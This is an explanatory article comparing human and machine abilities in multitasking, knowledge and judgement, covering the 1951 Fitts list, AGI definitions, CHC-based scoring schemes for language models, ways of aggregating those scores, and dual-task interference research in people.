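# Multitasking, knowledge and judgement in new situations: how human and machine abilities compare, and how the gap is measured

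## Where the comparison comes from and the terms it needs

Most comparisons of human and machine abilities go back to a list of eleven statements that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published in March 1951, when they were planning research on air traffic control. The list set out what people did better than the machines of the day, and vice versa. Machines then had the advantage in doing several things at once, and people in storing and recalling knowledge and in judging well in situations that nobody had prepared for. All three capacities are still in dispute.

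Today the dispute is mostly about language models, the neural networks that are trained to predict text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is part of a larger dispute over whether such systems have general intelligence, meaning the ability to do, or learn to do, the wide range of mental tasks that people can. An AI system with general intelligence at about the human level is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

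### The 1951 list

American aviation authorities were planning a new traffic control system and did not know how much of it to automate. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described four options. The system could run by itself, either unmonitored or with people watching for faults. Machines could do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people, or people could stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. As the group pointed out, people who decide to build a machine for some operation usually assume that it will do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person, and engineers had few rules for deciding. The group's list comparing people and machines was a first attempt to supply some. A shortened version follows.

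| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
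| Inductive reasoning | Highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The last entry for machines was based largely on a human weakness. Fitts and colleagues wrote that when a task calls for people's highest intellectual abilities, they behave like a "one-channel computer" and can attend effectively to only one problem at a time. This limit did not apply to reflexes or automatic processes such as breathing. Long practice lets people combine activities, but even then they may be switching rapidly between them. The only solution the group saw was to assign more people to the job.

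Machines were better than people at holding data for a short time and then erasing it for the next task, but people had the advantage in memory over years. People forget much of what they see and hear, but they add what they keep to a mass of earlier material and can recall it long afterwards. The group thought that judgement came largely from this kind of memory. A traffic controller copes with an emergency unlike any he has seen by drawing on cases that resemble it, including some he has only heard about. A machine of 1951 would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Engineers would therefore need people for any work they could not reduce to fixed procedures.

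Engineers took up the list because it turned a vague design question into a series of small comparisons. Read literally, it assigns the tasks in the right-hand column to machines and the rest to people. But the report acknowledged that some of its statements were little better than informed opinion, that cost and training also mattered, and that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. In 1962 Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" and argued that anyone who understood exactly how a person performs a function could in principle build a device to perform it as well or better. If he was right, the left-hand column lists abilities that psychologists could not yet explain, and its entries could move to the other column as explanations improved.

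Public opinion has shifted on some of the abilities in the 1951 Fitts list. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries about the list's eleven statements. Respondents now rated machines better than humans at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey recorded beliefs and did not test any machines. Researchers still use the list. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes an experiment on whether its principles still hold when a person and a robot handle an object together and must divide the control of position and force.

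### Two ideas of general intelligence

Defining general intelligence in machines takes more than a list of separate abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), condensed about seventy definitions into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) identifies two ideas in this definition. Achieving goals requires skill at tasks, and achieving them in a wide range of environments, some unknown in advance, requires the ability to learn new skills.

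Researchers have long defined AI both by how well machines perform tasks and by whether they can learn new ones. In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the field as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which defines AI by performance alone. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does, and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought of AI as making machines do tasks they had never seen and had not been prepared for. The term AGI has carried both meanings from the start. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.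 The definition there includes learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created.

The case for putting learning first is that people and machines can acquire skills in different ways. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, which is good evidence that they could learn many other things. A chess program gives no such evidence, because its engineers may have supplied the rules, the strategies or a practically unlimited number of practice games. In Chollet's phrase, they can "buy" skill with prior knowledge and data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills.

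Those who put breadth first can answer that we can at least list what a person can do and then check it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced an earlier division into narrow and general systems with five levels. A system at the highest level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

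Each approach can fail in its own way. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a definition by performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet it, while a definition by learning can be reduced to aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that definitions by breadth count what a system produces but ignore the resources it used, and that definitions by learning rarely explain what learning is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more radically. It denies that human thinking is general in any meaningful way, and so rejects humans as the standard of comparison. It grants, however, that definitions based on learning provide a clear measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks.

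*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that a large fixed repertoire is weak evidence of adaptability, and that fast learning within a narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. An evaluator interested in both adaptability and breadth therefore has to test both. A measure of adaptability should also count the demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments that a new task requires.

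### Acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell made a similar distinction within adult mental capacity, between reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge. He described the first, fluid ability, as a general power to perceive relations between things, whether familiar or new, and thought that it grew until adolescence and then slowly declined. He described the second, crystallized ability, as habits of discrimination in a particular field, which a person first built up using fluid ability and which no longer need insight to work.

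Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, argues from the two men's letters that Cattell adopted the idea from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had come to it by testing people after brain surgery. One man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe did very well on language tests but poorly on several tests without language, one of which he failed completely. Anyone who had only talked with him or given him the standard intelligence test would have thought his intellect was unharmed. Hebb concluded that a single score was useless for such patients and that different abilities had to be tested separately. For the same reason, some AI evaluators now draw up a cognitive profile, which gives a score for each mental ability.

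A puzzle from Cattell's student John Horn can be solved with either of the two abilities. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers school algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients and calculates *x* + 2 × ½(100 − *x*), which comes to 100. A child who has never met algebra may notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the average is one shoe per patient and the answer is again 100.

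The answer alone does not show which route someone took. Cattell made much the same point when he wrote that intelligence tests at every age measure the combined result of both abilities. The problem is worse with language models, because their training data may include an enormous number of worked problems, perhaps even the one on the test. When a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them, evaluators call it contamination. Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall, even though the questions look the same.

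### How a language model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text split into small pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be several. People read by sight or touch, whereas a model receives the tokens directly. Burnell and colleagues note that converting text into tokens loses some detail, as seen in the trouble models have with spelling.

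A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. The training software runs a vast quantity of text through the model, compares each predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. Facts about chemistry or French history help with prediction, so traces of them end up in the weights. Developers then train the model further with examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks approve. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model.

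To produce an answer, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Many current models generate a long passage of intermediate reasoning this way before the part the user reads. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents supplied and the model's own output so far.

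A user can explain the rules of an invented game in the context window, and the model can then play it without any change to its weights. In a new conversation, the model no longer has the rules unless someone supplies them again. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the context. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* finds ambiguities in definitions of AGI based on learning, including whether what happens within the context counts as learning.

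By itself, a model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that feeds it inputs, carries its notes or reasoning forward and executes its actions. Suppose a user wants a bug in a program fixed. The harness puts the request into the context window with a description of the available tools, such as one for opening files and one for running code. The model outputs a request to open a certain file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the context. The model then outputs a correction and a request to run the program, and the harness returns any error messages. This cycle continues until the bug is fixed or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools.

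This arrangement makes it harder to say what a test has measured. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the same model will then appear more or less intelligent depending on its harness, much as a person might appear cleverer with a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they ask that the people whose measured performance serves as the human baseline for comparison have the tools that the AI system is expected to use.

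### Memory in people and in models

Working memory is the information that someone holds ready and manipulates while doing a task. A person multiplying 17 by 6 in their head uses it to remember 60 while working out 42. Long-term memory is information that remains available after the task or conversation in which the person learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide long-term memory into storage, the ability to take in and keep new information, and retrieval, the ability to recall it quickly and accurately. The division is useful because one can fail without the other.

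A language model's context window is the nearest thing it has to working memory, and its weights, which hold what it learned in training, are the nearest thing to long-term memory. Both comparisons are limited. A context window can hold the exact text of a long document, which no human working memory can do, and it empties when the conversation ends. Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely was considered one of the machine's strengths in 1951, and the description still fits. The weights allow retrieval but normally store nothing new during use, whereas a person's long-term memory constantly does both. Many harnesses make up for this by saving notes to a file and loading them into a later context window. Burnell and colleagues warn against applying terms for human memory mechanisms to AI systems at all, and prefer to ask how well a system keeps track of information over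 time, whatever mechanism it uses.

The three capacities from the 1951 list raise three questions about current systems. How much does performance suffer when a person or a machine has several tasks at once? How much does each know, how reliably can each recall it, and can a machine learn something new after training and keep it? Which judges a situation better when it resembles nothing in the person's experience or the model's training?

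## Scoring a machine on a profile of human abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century developing ways to measure separate mental abilities in people, and two groups of AI researchers have built on that work to plan tests for machines. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a scheme that scores a system on ten abilities and adds the results into one percentage. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different list of ten abilities and a procedure for comparing a system's score on each with the scores of a sample of people.

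### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to account for the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, which leaves much for narrower abilities to explain.

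Psychologists look for those abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across people. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of such studies and arranged the abilities in three layers. Kevin McGrew later combined Carroll's layers with Cattell and Horn's theory of fluid and crystallized ability to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version has *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, smell and touch.

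Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They say that since about 2000 almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one by an examiner have followed it, openly or implicitly. They also refer readers to its critics.

### Ten domains and an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues turned CHC theory into a test for machines. They left out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or moving parts. They split the ability to store and retrieve long-term memories into two domains and combined the various kinds of speed into one. Each of the resulting ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 would be an AGI by their definition.

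| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
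| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas from stored knowledge quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
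| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the two OpenAI models come from sight and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero in both domains because the group counted it as unable to process images or sound. The other large gains were in reasoning (7 points) and mathematics (6).

The subtests show where GPT-5 lost points. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. The group illustrates adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule using only feedback on each attempt. In memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. The score for long-term storage was zero because nothing carried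 over from one session to the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks with examples, and anyone can use it to assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can rephrase the questions or write new ones, which gives some protection against contamination. But two careful graders may arrive at different totals, which the group accepts, so a difference of two or three points between systems means little.

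A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree implies, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it has 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing schemes, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The group tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, and several generations of models have come out since. GPT-5's total of 57 measures one product in 2025 and does not show how a model from December 2026 would score.

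### How ten scores become one

GPT-5's domain scores, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, for an average of 57. In an average, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could total 90 with a zero for memory storage and still be crippled by something like amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

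Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the total should penalise such gaps. One way is to use the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5, which scores 0 on storage, has a geometric mean of 0. The measure is extremely sensitive near the bottom of the scale. If GPT-5's storage score rose to 1, its geometric mean would rise to 39. If the storage score rose to 30, the geometric mean would be 54, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60.

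Fourati uses a family of averages instead of picking one. Each raises the scores to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, weak domains count for more. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's scores above give 49. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives weak domains even more weight. Fourati plots the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve as a measure of coherence. A system with equal scores in all ten domains would have a flat curve, so its coherence score would equal its ordinary average. GPT-4 scores 7 on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24.

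In these calculations, Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formulas from breaking down. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16, but that score depends mainly on the replacement value. A thousandth of full marks would have given about 31, and a billionth about 8. The coherence measure depends much less on this choice. If the zero is left unchanged, the ten scores above still give about 22. Part of the small difference from 24 arises because Fourati worked from a GPT-5 total of 58.

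Fourati supports the lower figure with results from ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the lower figure and the puzzle scores are on unrelated scales, and the designers of a puzzle test can raise or lower its pass rate by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

Fourati also tries applying the strict rule within each domain, and GPT-5's score for hearing falls from 60 to almost nothing. GPT-5 transcribed speech perfectly but got zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. By the same rule, a person with no sense of rhythm would score next to nothing for hearing. Dividing an ability into more parts creates more chances for a single zero to bring the whole score down to almost nothing.

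Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, keeps the average but objects to the equal weights. Giving every domain 10% implies that speed matters as much as reasoning, which research on people does not support. Reynolds would instead weight each ability by how closely it correlates with *g* in people and how many other abilities depend on it. The human data would have 60 to 90% of the influence, and laboratories would report how the total changes across that range. Reynolds's illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for sight and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

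With those weights, GPT-5's total rises to about 64. This is awkward because Reynolds argues that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence, yet the illustrative weights reduce the penalty for missing memory. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point that experiments on AI systems should correct. For example, an evaluator could weaken one ability in a system and measure how much the others decline.

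Reynolds also criticises testing a system only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a fresh session tomorrow. One remedy is to repeat the whole set of tests under changed conditions and calculate how well the new profile correlates with the old one. But correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect correlation. The correlation therefore has to be reported alongside the scores.

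The choice of domains can matter even more than the choice of weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC, but gives half of its generality score to a single sensory and motor domain and compares memory and speed separately. A system with perfect marks in every other domain but no ability to sense or move would get 50%. The same lack of movement would barely lower its score under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues.

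| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 27 | 57 |
| Illustrative unequal weights (Reynolds) | 30 | 64 |
| Coherence measure (Fourati) | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean, zeros kept | 0 | 0 |

All four rows use essentially the same judgements of what the two models could do, but they penalise weaknesses by different amounts. The right penalty depends on what someone wants to know. The missing memory doesn't matter to someone who needs a document translated, but it does matter to someone who wants a colleague for the next six months, and that person can't see the problem from the average.

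### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total at all. They drew their list from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models of the mind, and they describe it as a starting point. Eight faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
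- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several others. Speed is missing from the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The group wants evaluators to record it for every faculty instead.

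The procedure has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private to prevent contamination, and each should isolate one ability as far as possible. They should vary in format and in difficulty for people, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks. Third, evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and the ten percentages form its cognitive profile. The paper illustrates this with three invented systems and contains no scores for real ones.

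The two schemes treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would include a system's built-in tools in the test, noting that the human brain is modular too. Hendrycks and colleagues see some of the same aids as "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a weakness. In their view, a very long context window can make up for an inability to store memories, but it takes a lot of computation and fails for work that needs weeks of accumulated context. A search tool can also make up for unreliable recall. An agent that keeps good notes in a file could therefore do well on memory in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, while Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know how well it remembers without the file.

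Scoring an agent together with its tools suits a customer, who gets the notes file with the agent and cares only whether the combination works. A researcher who wants to know why the agent fails in its third week needs to know that its memory is a file. Publishing results with and without the tools would serve both, although this is not always possible with a commercial product.

### Where multitasking, knowledge and judgement fall

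Neither scheme follows the division of the 1951 Fitts list, so the three capacities land in different places.

| Capacity | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks at once | No domain; one test within working memory comes close | Attention and executive functions |
| Storing and recalling knowledge | General knowledge, memory storage, memory retrieval | Memory and learning, with metacognition for knowing what one knows |
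| Judgement in new situations | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning and problem solving |

Knowledge makes up 30 of the 100 points in the AGI score, and GPT-5 earned 13 of those 30. Reasoning about new problems makes up another 10, and GPT-5 earned 7. Multitasking accounts for at most part of the 2 points for combining sight and sound in working memory. The relevant test is the dual n-back, in which the test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time and reports when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

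Burnell and colleagues list more of the abilities that multitasking needs. Their attention faculty includes how much a system can focus on at once and how well it shifts focus. Their executive functions include switching between tasks, working memory and resolving conflicts between goals. But a system could do well on each of these separately and still perform badly when doing two tasks at once. To check this, an evaluator needs a dual-task experiment, which compares performance on a task done alone and alongside another. Neither list includes such an experiment, so a complete profile on either scheme might not show how well a system multitasks.

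The fit is imperfect for judgement too. Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as reasoning about problems that nobody can solve with learned habits alone. For Fitts and his colleagues, judgement also drew on memories of similar cases. Judgement in this sense is closer to Google DeepMind's composite faculty of problem solving, which includes finding relevant knowledge and similar past episodes.

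### The contest for new tests

Some faculties still lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. On 17 March 2026, Google DeepMind opened a contest for new tests of these five faculties on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants had until 16 April and that the $200,000 in prizes included four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

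*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* includes one entrant's test of planning, in which a model draws up a staff rota. A conventional program works out the best possible rota, so the evaluator can give a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. Rotas ranged from 105 to 3,360 slots. Across all the models tested, the average score was 81.5 on small rotas, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 100 on small rotas and 53.8 on large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall but second among the top four on large rotas, at 47.6, which suggests that testing only one size could have given a misleading ranking. All of these models are from the first half of 2026. The scale measures distance from a perfect rota, so we would still need a human baseline to tell whether 53.8 is better or worse than a person would manage.

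The results came out on 1 June. According to an opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also reports complaints on the discussion site Hacker News that another winning entry was plainly the work of an AI. It doesn't name that entry or give any evidence beyond the complaints, and it goes on to recommend software products. The dispute drew more than 200 comments. Even if an AI did write the entry, the test could be sound, and the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues ask for in their own procedure would settle whether it is.

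Google DeepMind announced another test on 24 November 2026. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents 544 prompts for testing how reliable language models are. The questions are simple and everyday, and the aim is to see whether a model gets them right every time and not just once, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A model that answers a question correctly on 95% of attempts has only about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row. Burnell and colleagues had already warned that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially when the task has many steps.

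### Choosing the people to compare with

Every claim that a machine is above or below human level depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover a wide range of people, but also to have abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. Participants should get the same tools, instructions and examples as the machine, and answer in the same format.

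These rules exclude some common shortcuts, such as comparing a model that can run code with people who have only a pencil. They also make the study expensive, because many people have to take a series of tests for each of ten faculties.

Even with a good sample, "human level" can mean several things. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median person on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half the people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, and if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A machine that scored above the median on all ten would be more evenly capable than most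 of the people in the sample.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that current systems already qualify as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on performance supports this claim, but one based on a profile of human abilities does not, because a system can do well on many tasks and still score zero on an ability in the profile.

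Other tests use different standards. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that people with no training could solve every one. This shows what people can do, but not how well a typical person does on the whole set. Commercial intelligence tests have norms, which are tables of scores from a large sample of people. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used such norms to convert the results of six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into human percentiles on the WAIS-IV, a widely used intelligence test for adults. A percentile from norms is easy to obtain, but the people in the tables took the test under an examiner's supervision and did not read the questions the way a machine does.

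### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine

The main objection to all these schemes is that a test validated on people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of digits because those who do it well also tend to do well on other tasks that need working memory, including many that matter outside the laboratory. A language model can copy the list from its context window, so a correct answer may not predict success on any of those other tasks, as it would in a person.

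The AGI scores contain a possible example. Reynolds notes that people with strong fluid reasoning tend to have strong working memory too. GPT-4 received full marks for working memory in text but none for on-the-spot (fluid) reasoning. An examiner who saw this profile in a person would suspect a mistake, though the marks are coarse and this is only one model.

A broader test of the objection is whether different models' scores correlate across tasks as people's do. Krakauer treated models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, as the tests. Nineteen models had results on the same five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer calculated how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated across the models, then found the single combination of scores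 that accounted for the most variation. It accounted for 90%, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of people. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66%.

Models appear to have more general intelligence than people do, in the statistical sense, but this may be because the sample mixes older and newer models. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Similarly, early language models generally did badly on benchmarks and later ones generally do well, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. People taking an intelligence test don't differ in this way, because they are not successive versions of one product. Krakauer acknowledges this problem and adds that the models learned from overlapping collections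 of text and that laboratories work to improve their results on well-known benchmarks.

The pattern also changed over time. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. By then some models generated long passages of reasoning before they answered. A second factor seemed to emerge, separating the ability to search for a solution from the ability to recall facts, similar to Cattell's fluid and crystallized abilities. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer says. If the split is real, a single total summarizes what models can do less well than it used to, which strengthens the case for using a profile.

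Ilić and Gignac thought the benchmark results were evidence of achievement, which is close to crystallized ability, and found little sign of fluid ability. A high general factor could then mean that models have learned a great deal in many fields, without indicating how they would cope with a new one.

These results also weaken the case for using weights from human data. Reynolds relies on how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in people. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models, the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so the machine data give no reason to weight one of them above another. None of the five benchmarks tests memory storage, hearing or speed, so the data can't show how to weight those abilities.

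Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They test many narrow abilities directly because a system might complete a broader task by using a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. To get credit for an ability, a system needs a good score on an existing set of questions, but that is usually not enough. They also advise evaluators to check whether the score holds when the wording changes slightly. These checks deal with memorised answers and lucky choices of questions. The choice of ten domains depends on how abilities group together in people, and the checks do not show that abilities group the same way in a machine.

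Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, use faculties such as memory to describe what a system can accomplish, without making claims about the mechanism. They expect that some aspects of human thinking will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities missing from the list. On this view, a low score shows only which human abilities the system lacks. But evaluators also want to predict how a system will behave at work, and for that the scores need the kind of evidence that supports human tests, such as the finding that *g* predicts people's educational attainment and job performance. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in dealing with people, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate either link.

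## What limits people, and what lets machines work in parallel

Neither of the two scoring schemes includes a dual-task experiment, but psychologists have run such experiments on people since at least the 1930s. The results largely support the 1951 claim by Fitts and his colleagues that people attend to one problem at a time, although researchers still disagree about why. By contrast, one language model can answer many people at once and process a whole document in parallel, but it writes each answer one token at a time. Only some of this parallel work resembles a person cooking dinner while helping a child with homework.

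### The delay before a second response

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed laboratory studies in which even very easy tasks interfered with each other badly. In daily life, people rarely notice any trouble in doing two easy things together, such as talking while driving or reading a magazine on an exercise bicycle.

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and, a moment later, sees a letter. They say whether the tone was high or low and press a key to show which letter they saw. As the experimenter shortens the gap between the tone and the letter, people take longer to respond to the letter, while their response time to the tone often hardly changes. C. W. Telford, apparently the first to demonstrate the effect, named it the psychological refractory period in 1931, after the brief period when a nerve cell that has just fired does not respond to normal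 stimulation.

The delay appears even when people answer one task aloud and the other with a foot, so clumsy hands are not the cause. It also appears when a sound is followed by a light, so it doesn't depend on overloading one sense. Surprise doesn't explain it either, because the delay persists when the gap between the two stimuli is the same on every trial, and almost vanishes when people see the first stimulus but don't have to respond to it. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts the delay at half a second or more in some cases. At 30 miles per hour, half a second would add about 7 metres to a car's braking distance.

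### One decision at a time

Pashler divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, deciding on a response and carrying it out. In his account, people can perceive one thing while deciding about another, but they can make only one decision at a time, so the second has to wait until the first is finished.

Suppose two tasks each take 100 milliseconds (ms) to perceive, 150 ms to decide and 100 ms to respond, so either takes 350 ms alone. The first stimulus appears at time 0. The person perceives it by 100 ms, decides by 250 ms and completes the response at 350 ms. The second stimulus appears at 50 ms. The person perceives it by 150 ms but can't start the second decision until the first ends at 250 ms. The second decision then takes until 400 ms and the response until 500 ms. That is 450 ms after the second stimulus appeared, 100 ms longer than the task takes alone, because the second decision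 had to wait 100 ms.

If the second stimulus comes at 300 ms instead, the first decision is already over, and the second response takes the usual 350 ms. With these numbers, there is no delay when the gap is 150 ms or more. Below that, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to the second response time, and many real experiments come close to this pattern.

The explanation also predicts the effect of making one stage harder. Suppose the second stimulus is dim and takes 50 ms longer to perceive. At a gap of 50 ms, the person would have spent that time waiting anyway, so the response still takes 450 ms. At a gap of 300 ms, there is no wait to absorb the delay, so the response takes 400 ms. In the same way, a customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while queuing leaves the bank no later. But a harder decision should add the same amount at every gap, because the decision starts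 only after any wait is over, like the customer's time with the teller.

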